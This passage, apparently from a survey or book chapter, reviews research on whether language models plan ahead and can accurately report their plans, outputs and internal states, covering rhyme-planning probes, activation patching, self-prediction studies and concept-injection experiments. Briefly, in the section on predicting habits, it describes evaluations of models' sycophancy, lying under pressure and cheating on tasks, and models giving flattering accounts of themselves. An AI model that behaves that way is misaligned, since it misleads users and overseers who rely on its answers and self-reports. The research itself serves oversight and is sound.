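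Other models can rhyme without planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a representation of a later word as a plan only if suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word altogether. No representation met all three conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, so the model apparently improvised the rhyme.

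The same model did plan some of its computer code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming problems that it had solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They did not reach either conclusion about the other 36. In one of the 13, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. While writing the list's name, "digits", it already represented the command "sort" that would follow. When the researchers suppressed "sort", the model began a different program, which failed.

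A model can also have more than one plan at a time. On a problem that called for a formula, Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) represented both a symbol from the correct formula and one from an incorrect formula. Suppressing the symbol from the incorrect formula led the model to the right answer. If such a model named only one of its plans, its report would be true but incomplete.

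### Do small models plan their rhymes?

The 2026 studies of open models seem to disagree about this. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, they retrieve the sound they need from the end of the first line. When the researchers changed the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions produced a different rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning.

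If a model plans backward from a rhyme, the words before the rhyme should also prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each second line and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it supplied a replacement. The model produced that rhyme equally often whether the preceding words came from a steered line or from the original, so the words written under steering had apparently done little to prepare for it. There were some local exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

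*What's the plan?* concludes that implicit planning is universal and occurs in models with as few as one billion parameters. The researchers averaged the activations for lines that end in one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for lines that end in another, and used the difference to steer each model at a single position. They could usually change the rhyme this way. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the rest of the second line without steering. The model ended the line with the intended rhyme sound more often than chance, and almost as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones, so the words before the rhyme did lead towards it.

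Both studies include Qwen-3 models, so a difference between model families can't explain the disagreement, but their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while they compared the two sets of preceding words, which may have masked any benefit from those words. The regeneration test in *What's the plan?* isolates the effect of the words, which makes it more sensitive. But it also counts preparation over any distance, so a model that settles on "night" shortly before the end and then writes "in the" would pass.

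That may be roughly what happens. *What's the plan?* traced the mechanism in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected word choice only towards the end of the second. Small models probably prepare for their rhymes a few words ahead. There is much less evidence that they shape a whole line from its beginning, as Claude did with the rabbit.

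A similar difference appears in the choice between "a" and "an". *What's the plan?* steered models from one noun to another at the question mark ending a question, and the choice of article shifted in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen ran a harder test of whether models could choose the correct article without steering. The steering vector also contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, which may include a direct preference for one article. The accountant experiment separates the noun from the article more carefully.

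### Where the plan is

A model could store the rhyme in its representation of the first line's last word or at the line break that follows. If the rhyme is stored only at the last word, the model may just be looking up the sound when it needs it, whereas moving the information to the line break in advance is more like preparing the next line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested these positions in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Using probes, they found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymed with "fear", it must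 have used information from that position.

Patching the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded 63 per cent of the time at the best layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, although probes had detected the rhyme there. Patching the last word worked well in those two models. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word mattered in the early layers, and the line break mattered instead from about halfway through. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. The 63 per cent figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

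*What's the plan?* also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma3 27B. It had a pronounced effect in only one other model, Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui repeated their patching experiment with steering vectors and got the same result. The studies agree where they overlap, and the location of the plan seems to depend on the model, not the method. Nobody knows why the Gemma models differ from the others, but size alone can't explain it, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the line break.

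Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so their main test covers forward planning but not backward planning. They also leave open whether Gemma normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when someone puts a different rhyme there. The more immediate lesson for anyone checking self-reports is that a probe would have given the same result on Qwen, Llama and Gemma, even though two of the three apparently didn't use the information it detected.

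### Horizons and unused alternatives

How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured this without relying on probes. They trained small language models on artificial tasks, compressed their activations into a limited set of codes, and counted how often the codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces our uncertainty about another:

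I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of codes. Suppose A summarises the activations for the text so far and B summarises those for a later word. If the two are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), which makes each logarithm, and therefore the total, zero. The more we can tell about B from A, the higher the total.

When the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. When they had to find a route through a network of numbered points, it stayed high along the route. On short routes, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked backwards from the goal.

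Each network had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model wrote one of the correct routes, the researchers measured how much information its earlier activations held about the other. With standard training, the activations evidently held some trace of the unused correct route. They shared 7.6 times as much information with it as with the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long ones.

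*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains why mutual information between the activations and both routes doesn't show that the model considered both. The prompt describes the whole network, so the activations may reflect its layout even if the model never followed the second route. Even if the model did follow that route internally, doing so may not have influenced its choice. Mutual information can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only association.

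Sion's own experiments had a related problem. In one, a probe that could identify the chosen option could find the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of tasks with the same chosen option but a different unchosen option that led onwards. Without this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model may still have represented the alternatives in a way this probe could not detect. A statement such as "I also considered the other route" is therefore much harder to check than a statement about the next rhyme.

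A model that reasons in writing may not have a final answer to report until very late. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its chain of thought. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes did little better than chance until the model had finished counting, when their accuracy rose above 90 per cent. On easier questions, Xu and colleagues found early hints of the answer and attribute them to rough pattern-matching. If we interrupted the model halfway through its count and it said that it had not settled on an answer, it would probably be right.

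### Agents that play games

Plans are easier to read in game-playing agents, because researchers can list the possible moves in advance. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to think ahead. The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for testing moves.

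Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given only the board, so their accuracy did not come just from working out a solution to the puzzle.

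Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, so the researchers could follow a plan as it developed. The agent extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, replaced a blocked route with a longer one, and sometimes reassigned a box to another target. By altering these representations, the researchers could make the agent form and carry out a different plan. This is causal evidence, which the story probes lacked, and it covers a sequence of moves instead of one word.

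Some systems search explicitly. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model of its game and uses it to examine possible continuations before each move, through Monte Carlo tree search. Its programmers can record which continuations it examined and how it rated them. The record shows what the system considered, though not why the network rated a position highly. It is hard to establish what a language model considered when choosing a route.

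Neither the Sokoban agent nor MuZero uses language. Researchers have a good answer key for their plans, but no self-reports to mark with it.

### Longer intentions

Nearly all the plans researchers have confirmed by intervention concern a single word, a rhyme sound or a short series of moves. An intention to hide a mistake, or to finish a job with minimal effort, might never appear as a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing circuits back from a representation of a broader action, such as refusing a request, but few researchers have tried this.

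Experiments with stories show how hard it is to move from finding planned words to finding longer plans. Jung and colleagues steered a model called OLMo towards or away from events that change relationships between characters. At one fairly high strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points when they steered towards them and fell by 24 when they steered away. But they steered at every token, so the result shows that they could influence the story, not that OLMo had already planned it. The same method did not give them comparable control over another model, Gemma. A model may also write a coherent story without a fixed plan, because the story's characters and conflicts rule out many events without determining which one comes next.

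Plans that change are another difficulty. Nainani and colleagues look for representations of words that appear later in the finished text, so their method would miss a plan that the model formed and then dropped. A test that used their results as its answer key would then count a true report of that plan as false. Lindsey and colleagues found the unused "habit" alongside "rabbit", but only by examining the features of individual poems, which is slow.

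The models in these experiments are also fairly small or old. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the largest model in the accountant experiment had 14 billion parameters. Larger models may well plan further ahead, since planning ability grew with size in Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that models plan more when their training makes them deal with the consequences of their own earlier words, as some reinforcement learning does. Few transcoders are publicly available for large models, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the accountant experiment on them.

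## Asking models to predict their own output

A model's output is easier to check than its plan. Researchers can ask a model how it would answer a prompt, give it that prompt in a separate conversation, and compare its prediction with its actual answer. In one example from *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a model has to say how it would reply to someone who introduces herself as Eliza. It might predict "Hello Eliza, I am Bob" when it would really greet her and offer to help. It might also misunderstand the question and answer as if the user had just changed her name.

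The Second Chance Game tests this ability indirectly, since a model can reliably avoid its usual answer only if it can predict that answer. Answers to direct questions are easier to interpret, but a correct prediction proves little by itself. Almost any chatbot would greet Eliza and offer to help, so another chatbot could have predicted the reply too.

To test for privileged access, researchers need a second model to predict the first model's output, given the same question and the same information about the first model. If the second model's predictions are as accurate as the first model's own, the first model could have relied on general knowledge of how language models behave.

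### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the experiment that most later studies build on or criticise. They asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second letter, whether it would be an odd or even number, or whether it would favour gaining wealth. If asked for the answer itself, a model could have responded to the prompt without predicting anything. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

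Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To create a second observer, they fine-tuned a different model on the same kind and number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama. Since each model beat the other at predicting itself, the advantage can't just reflect which model is more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5's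 advantage over its observer was less than one percentage point.

The trained models also became better at predicting how often their answers would have a given property, although their training examples showed only the most likely answer. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70 per cent of the time. On this task, Llama's average error in predicting such frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while training the observer reduced its error only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

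In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered prompts, but the new examples included no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent, so it had evidently not just memorised facts about itself.

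### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own output by self-simulation. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. The researchers did not look inside the models to check, but the hypothesis explains why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its answers, because anything that changes how a model continues a sentence should also change its simulation of doing so.

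It would also explain why, even after training, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. A model runs many separate times to write a long answer, and it can't fit all those runs into the computation behind a one-word prediction.

The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to overseers. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on claims about how prompt changes would affect one of these models, the other judged such claims as well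 as the model itself did.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on which their models succeeded have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can run it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes running the model instead of asking it to predict its answer. Models were very poor at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances, so the researchers let them send the altered case to a copy of themselves and read the answer.

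Self-simulation need not involve any monitoring. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey interprets the results as showing that a model has privileged access to its own learned concepts, but not that it is aware of its own processing. An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* suggests that self-prediction may require only learned associations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use an arbitrary label as the first or second word of its response to each of 500 prompts. It then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. It had learned to associate each prompt with a label, and including the prompt in a question was apparently enough to elicit that label.

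### Near-identical observers

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might therefore predict its own output better than such an observer can simply because the observer is less similar to it. A woman's twin may predict what she will order for dinner better than a stranger could, without any access to her thoughts. The best observer would be a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point.

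They tested 21 open models, including some near twins, without any fine-tuning. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a small grammatical detail. For sentences S₁ and S₂, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to them:

Direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A positive value means the model is more likely to write S₁. The model also answered questions such as which sentence is better English, and its preference was calculated from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than those of a very similar model.

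The models showed no such advantage. The correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25 on 294 pairs for which the models did not all agree. Replies matched the preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than another model's. They found the same when models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer to make the models agree. Restricting the analysis to the largest models made no difference.

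This is a much better control than the one in *Looking Inward*, but the question is less suitable, because a model can use its knowledge of English to answer "Which sentence is better English?" well without using its own probabilities. Binder and colleagues asked models what they themselves would write, and found an advantage only after training, so the two sets of results are compatible. Neither group ran the decisive experiment, which would train both a model and a nearly identical one to predict the first model's output.

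The same doubt applies to some more recent positive evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help other models predict it, and do so better than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. Some of the models could draw on their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing first, also had an advantage. However, the outside explanations came from different model families, so the advantage may again come from similarity.

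### A model's temperature

How much an observer matters depends partly on the definition of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. This definition does not require privileged access.

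Comșa and Shanahan use the example of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The setting takes effect only after the model has computed its scores, so the model has no direct record of it. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature was high or low. It correctly answered "low" after writing that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and "high" after writing about hordes that stampeded "for love hidden in quivering scents". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They add that Gemini's judgements were not always right, and that they meant to clarify a concept, not to measure an ability.

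They do not accept everything that sounds introspective as introspection. A later Gemini model's account of how it composed a poem about elephants included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They think the model was most likely imitating the way people describe their own writing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that the definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever helped cause his report, but he has not introspected. They propose that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's report fails this test because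 anyone could read its sentence and make the same guess.

The condition about computation is there because an outsider with complete access to a model could in principle work out anything about it. A model would still count as introspecting if it could easily report something that an outsider could find only with a probe that takes a lot of computation. But the condition may exclude more than they intend. They cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access, but an outsider could run the model on the original prompt, with about the same computation, and get a more reliable answer than the model's prediction.

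They also tested whether the temperature reports were accurate. They had four GPT and Gemini models write "factual", "crazy" or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) at a range of temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

Song and colleagues then compared these reports with the judgements of models that saw only the sentence and the request behind it. Neither the reports nor the judgements were more accurate than guessing. The comparison was slightly unfair to the self-reports, because a model reporting on a high temperature also generated its report at that temperature, while the outside judges ran at temperature zero. But models that judged their own sentences at temperature zero did no better than models that judged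 another model's, although being able to detect words to which they would have given a low probability could in principle have helped them.

### Words and verdicts in Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* introduced the benchmark Introspect-Bench in March 2026, which tests models without fine-tuning or written reasoning. In one task, a model sees a creative-writing prompt and predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the third. In another, it reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step. The researchers then let it reason ten times, and they average the probabilities it gives.

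| Model | Word prediction | Verdict prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% |

In one further task, a model has to recognise which of several similar prompts led to its answer. In another, it writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a word. Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. *Me, Myself, and π* concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies.

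The comparison is too weak to support this. The observers received no training on the target's behaviour, so they did not have the information that a second observer needs. A model that always assumes others would write what it would write will predict itself better than it predicts them. The researchers also compared each model with an average of other models, and did not control for similarity as Song and colleagues had done. A close relative of the target might have matched its predictions of itself. (In places, the paper attributes the earlier self-prediction study to Saurav Kadavath. Its authors are Binder and colleagues.)

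It is also unclear how far ahead the models had to predict. The main description of the word task covers the first ten words of an answer, while the appendix mentions only the first three. Opening words are often conventional, so a model can predict its third word without knowing anything about how its answer will end.

The verdict task looks further ahead, and the most striking result comes from GPT-5.2. The researchers compared its probabilities after reasoning (p) with its prediction of them (p′) and with the immediate answer it gave when simply asked about the dilemma (p*). They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

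KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p′(a)]

The sum runs over the two actions. Suppose a model predicts that it will give action A a 70 per cent chance after reasoning, and then gives it 80 per cent. Its immediate answer would have been 50 per cent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.03 for the prediction and 0.19 for the immediate answer, so the prediction was closer. On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate answers to the probabilities it gave after reasoning.

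GPT-5.2 might have done this without knowing anything about itself, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. If reasoning leads to 70 per cent for action A, an immediate answer of 99 per cent has a divergence of 0.78, while an uninformative prediction of 50 per cent has a divergence of only 0.08. Asking a model what it would conclude after careful reasoning could lead it to hedge, and hedging alone might bring its prediction closer to the reasoned answer. Testing whether another model predicts GPT-5.2's verdicts equally well would help, but the researchers report no such comparison for this result.

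Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests another explanation. When they asked it to predict its verdict, its attention in one late layer spread more evenly over the text than when it answered immediately. Copying this pattern into the immediate answer reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift between the immediate answer and the prediction. They think the spread leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may have improved the model's thinking without giving it any access to its future verdict.

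### Predicting habits

Overseers often care more about how a model tends to behave, such as how often it gives in to pressure, than about its next answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this kind of self-knowledge with several second observers. They measured the behaviour of 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviours including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. On sycophancy, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many academic subjects. They scored it on whether it knew which subjects it would do this in more often.

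When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their behaviour, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The last figure probably overstates how well other models predict, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

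On some evaluations, most of the variation that the researchers could reliably measure was specific to the model, so knowledge of itself could have helped a model predict its behaviour. Larger models were no better at identifying this variation. Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general mainly made their answers more flattering. They gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves, by 0.15 on average when they saw only a description.

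These results are much less encouraging than those for trained models in *Looking Inward*, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest a plausible reason. A model computes its answer to a single prompt while processing it, so training can teach the model to report a property of that answer. But no single computation contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations. In their experiments, fine-tuning taught models to predict particular rates but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how a model had behaved before fine-tuning.

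### What probes read and what models say

A model may not be able to report information about its coming answer even if that information is present in its activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on the activations of models that had read a prompt but not begun to answer. The probes predicted several features of the answer, including its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution and which animal would appear in a story.

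The researchers then asked the models themselves to estimate the length of their answers. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, even after the models had seen worked examples. Most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. The models' unfamiliarity with counting tokens can't fully explain these results, because the measure compares rankings, and a model that always guessed half the real length would have scored perfectly.

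Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their upcoming answers than they can explicitly access. But the study did not test whether this information affects the answers, so it may not amount to a plan. A probe might, for example, predict length just from the kind of question the user asked. The probes were also trained on many answers of known length, while the models had at most a few examples. Training might not have helped the models, though, since response length was among the properties that the models in *Looking Inward* failed to learn to predict.

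*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "planning" to mean solving puzzles about actions and their consequences, such as whether an aeroplane could ever unload a parcel at a given place. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 models possible answers to these puzzles and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for probes trained on their activations. In 32.0 per cent of cases the probe was right and the model's output was wrong, and in 18.0 per cent both were wrong.

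Huang and colleagues call the 32 per cent "externalization failures", which implies that the models reached the right judgement but failed to express it. But the observed figures are almost what we should expect if the probe's accuracy were unrelated to the output's. With the probe right 66 per cent of the time and the output right half the time, the probe alone would be right in 0.66 × 0.50, or 33 per cent, of cases, and both would be wrong in 17 per cent. The case for hidden knowledge is stronger on puzzles about predicting the effects of an action, where the probes reached 88 per cent. Even there, the probe may have learned to combine facts about the puzzle that the model represented but never combined itself. The study also asked the models to judge answers to puzzles, not to report their own states or plans.

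### Missing access or a poor question

When a probe does better than a model's own report, the model may lack access to the information, or the question may have failed to draw it out. The wording matters. Blandfort and Pawar found that the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when they asked models which of two situations would lead to more of some behaviour, instead of asking for a rate. On one evaluation of harmful behaviour, models denied nearly everything when asked about themselves or any other named model, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general. They seem to have been holding back information about AI systems in general, not about themselves.

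Letting a model reason in writing does not reliably help it predict its own output. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a test in which models had to find a small change to a case that would alter their own decision. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its decisions explicitly as it reasoned, its success rate rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and many of the predictions they examined were wrong. They note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. A model may therefore have the relevant information without having learned to use it to answer questions about itself.

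Asking a model to predict its output can also change that output. Dong and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to estimate the length of their answer and then write it, but compared the estimate with an answer the model had written earlier without that instruction. If a model wrote 350 tokens the first time, then estimated 200 and wrote 200, its estimate would count as wrong even though it matched the length of the answer that followed.

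Comparing the estimate with the answer that follows it would avoid this problem, but a model that has just written "200" can read that number and adjust its answer to fit. A match might then show that the model controlled the answer's length rather than predicted it. Researchers could distinguish the two by altering whatever activations represent the length before the model gives its estimate, then checking whether the estimate changes.

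## Changing a model's internal state and asking what it notices

To check a model's report about its plan, researchers normally have to find out what the plan was, which is slow and often inconclusive. They can avoid much of this work by changing the model's activations themselves. If they add a representation of "bread" and the model then says it is thinking about bread, they know the report is right because they added that representation.

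Researchers can change only a model's activations, keeping the text the same, to show whether its report depends on the state it describes. Observation alone can't show this.

The drawback of this method is that the state is artificial. Models normally form plans without anyone adding a vector to their activations, so a model that can report an injected concept may still be unable to report a plan of its own.

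### Concept injection

The best-known experiments of this kind are Jack Lindsey's, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

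Here h stands for the recorded activations. The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, so what remains should mostly represent bread. To inject the concept, he added the vector to the activations at the same layer during a new conversation, multiplied by a strength α:

h → h + α · v(bread)

In the new conversation, Claude was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials. Claude was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

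Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, identified the concept, and reported the thought before using the word for it. The last condition excludes cases where a model only notices its own strange output. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then realised something was odd.

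Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words when the injection was made at the most effective strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic releases to users) reported an injected thought.

These figures make Claude's reports of an injection much more informative than its denials. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. If half of all trials included an injection, at least 87 per cent of Claude's reports of one would be right. In the same trials, about 45 per cent of its denials would be wrong if Claude denied an injection whenever it failed to detect one.

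In one failure, Claude mentioned the injected concept, "ocean", while denying that it had detected one: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. A model with "vegetables" added to its activations said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even successful replies included details that nobody could check. For example, Claude correctly named "constellations" but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing.

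Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The vectors might have made Claude more likely to say yes to anything, so he injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude didn't say yes any more often. A vector for bread might also have made Claude more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought would have let it do so. He therefore told Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. It still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

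Claude did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Even with the full explanation, base models' detection rates were no higher than their false-alarm rates. Training after pretraining therefore seems to be needed to bring out the ability.

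### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about a plan. It uses prefilling, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

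Claude could have detected this in two ways. It could have reread the conversation and judged that "bread" was a strange response to the sentence, as any reader could. Or it could have compared "bread" with the word it had been about to produce. A language model keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones, so some record of that word could still be available when the model reaches the question.

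Lindsey tested whether Claude used its earlier activations by keeping the text the same and adding the vector for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, before the forced word appeared. Claude then often accepted "bread" as the word it had intended. It also invented a reason for thinking of bread, although in one case it backed away from its explanation as too bizarre.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and forced words and compared four conditions:

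| What Lindsey injected | Where | Did Claude disown the word less often? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | No (baseline) |
| The forced word | Over the sentence, before the forced word | Yes, at some layers |
| A different, random word | Over the sentence, before the forced word | Less than with the forced word |
| The forced word | Over the later question about intent | No similar effect |

Claude can't have been judging only from the conversation, because the visible text was identical. The random-word condition shows that a general disturbance doesn't explain the whole effect, and the last condition shows that the timing matters. Claude's answer about what it had intended depended on what its activations represented before the word appeared, as a report of a prior intention should. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other Claude models showed it to some extent.

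It is less clear that the activations Claude relied on represented an intention. Lindsey added the vector over the words of the sentence, not at the point where Claude was about to answer. This could have made Claude interpret the sentence as having something to do with bread. When asked about its intention, Claude could then have worked out afresh what it would say in response to such a sentence and found "bread" a reasonable answer, which would be self-simulation with altered input. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence accurately, but it could have done so while misunderstanding the sentence. He acknowledges a spectrum between recomputing an answer from the original text and consulting a stored intention.

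Even if Claude did consult a stored prediction, it may not have represented that prediction as its own plan. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads might compare each word in a reply with what earlier activations had predicted. This comparison would help with processing text in general, because it measures how surprising each word is. Low surprise could then lead Claude to say "I meant that" without any further representation of what it had meant. Similarly, monkeys that act on their uncertainty may not represent that uncertainty at all.

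The question also included the word "bread", so Claude only had to decide whether it matched something in its earlier activations. An overseer would want Claude to name the planned word itself, preferably before writing it. People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and a model might likewise recognise a plan it couldn't have reported unprompted.

A stricter test would start with a plan that the model had formed itself. In the couplet about the carrot, researchers could suppress the representation of "rabbit" at the line break only, then stop Claude there and ask which rhyme it had in mind. If Claude consulted its stored plan, its answer should tend to change to "habit". If it worked out a new rhyme from the first line when asked, it should still tend to say "rabbit".

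### Hidden detection in an open model

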